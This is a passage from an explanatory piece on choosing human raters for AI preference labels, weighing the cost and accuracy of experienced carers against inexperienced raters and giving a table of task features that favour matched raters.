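If the inexperienced raters are right 62% of the time, the carer does nearly as well for about a quarter of the price. If they are right 72% of the time, three of them are slightly cheaper and slightly more accurate than the carer. A company could therefore save more by spending a few hours improving its instructions than by searching for carers, provided the better instructions raised the inexperienced raters' accuracy by ten percentage points.

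In the last row, the inexperienced raters are right 84% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 36% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a surface cue misleads them. Their average is still 72%, but a group of them is most accurate with seven raters, and even then it falls just short of the carer. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes its raters make as well as how many.

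The comparison is much the same if the developer collects one label per pair and uses a reward model to combine them. When two plans are close in quality, the information in a label is proportional to β squared, so one label from the carer carries about as much information as eight from raters who are right 62% of the time, which together cost $14.40, or about two from raters who are right 72% of the time, which together cost around $3.90. This also assumes that the raters don't share a bias.

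Finding the carers also costs money. If the 88 people in the screening example each spend two hours on the test at $18 an hour, the company pays $3,168. That adds 32 cents per pair if those who pass label 10,000 pairs. The eight people who passed without being carers are a bigger problem, because they would lower the group's average accuracy from 80% to about 76%. Nine independent raters who are each 62% accurate would together do better than that, but they would cost $16.20 per pair, so matching would still be cheaper.

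The invented prices leave out the value of a correct label. Paying $6 to learn which birthday poem is better may be a waste, but $23.40 is very little if the label stops a model from recommending a dangerous dose. The table below lists task features a developer can check before deciding whether to look for matched raters.

| Feature of the task | Favours matched raters | Makes matching unnecessary |
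|---|---|---|
| When quality becomes visible | Only in use, but people who have done the task can foresee it | On reading, as with warmth or layout |
| Difference between the outputs | Small, as between two answers from one model | Large enough for almost anyone to see |
| Inexperienced raters' mistakes | Shared, such as trusting a tidy plan | Independent, so that a few more labels correct them |
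| What a bad answer leaves out | Things that people think of only after doing the task | Things that a short rubric can list |
| Purpose of the label | To find out whether advice would work | To find out what the general public likes |
| Experienced people's views | They mostly agree once they have the same facts | They disagree because they want different things |
| How common the experience is | Rare among the company's raters | So common that most raters already have it |
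| Cost of a wrong label | High, as with medicines or a frail parent's safety | Low, as with a birthday poem |
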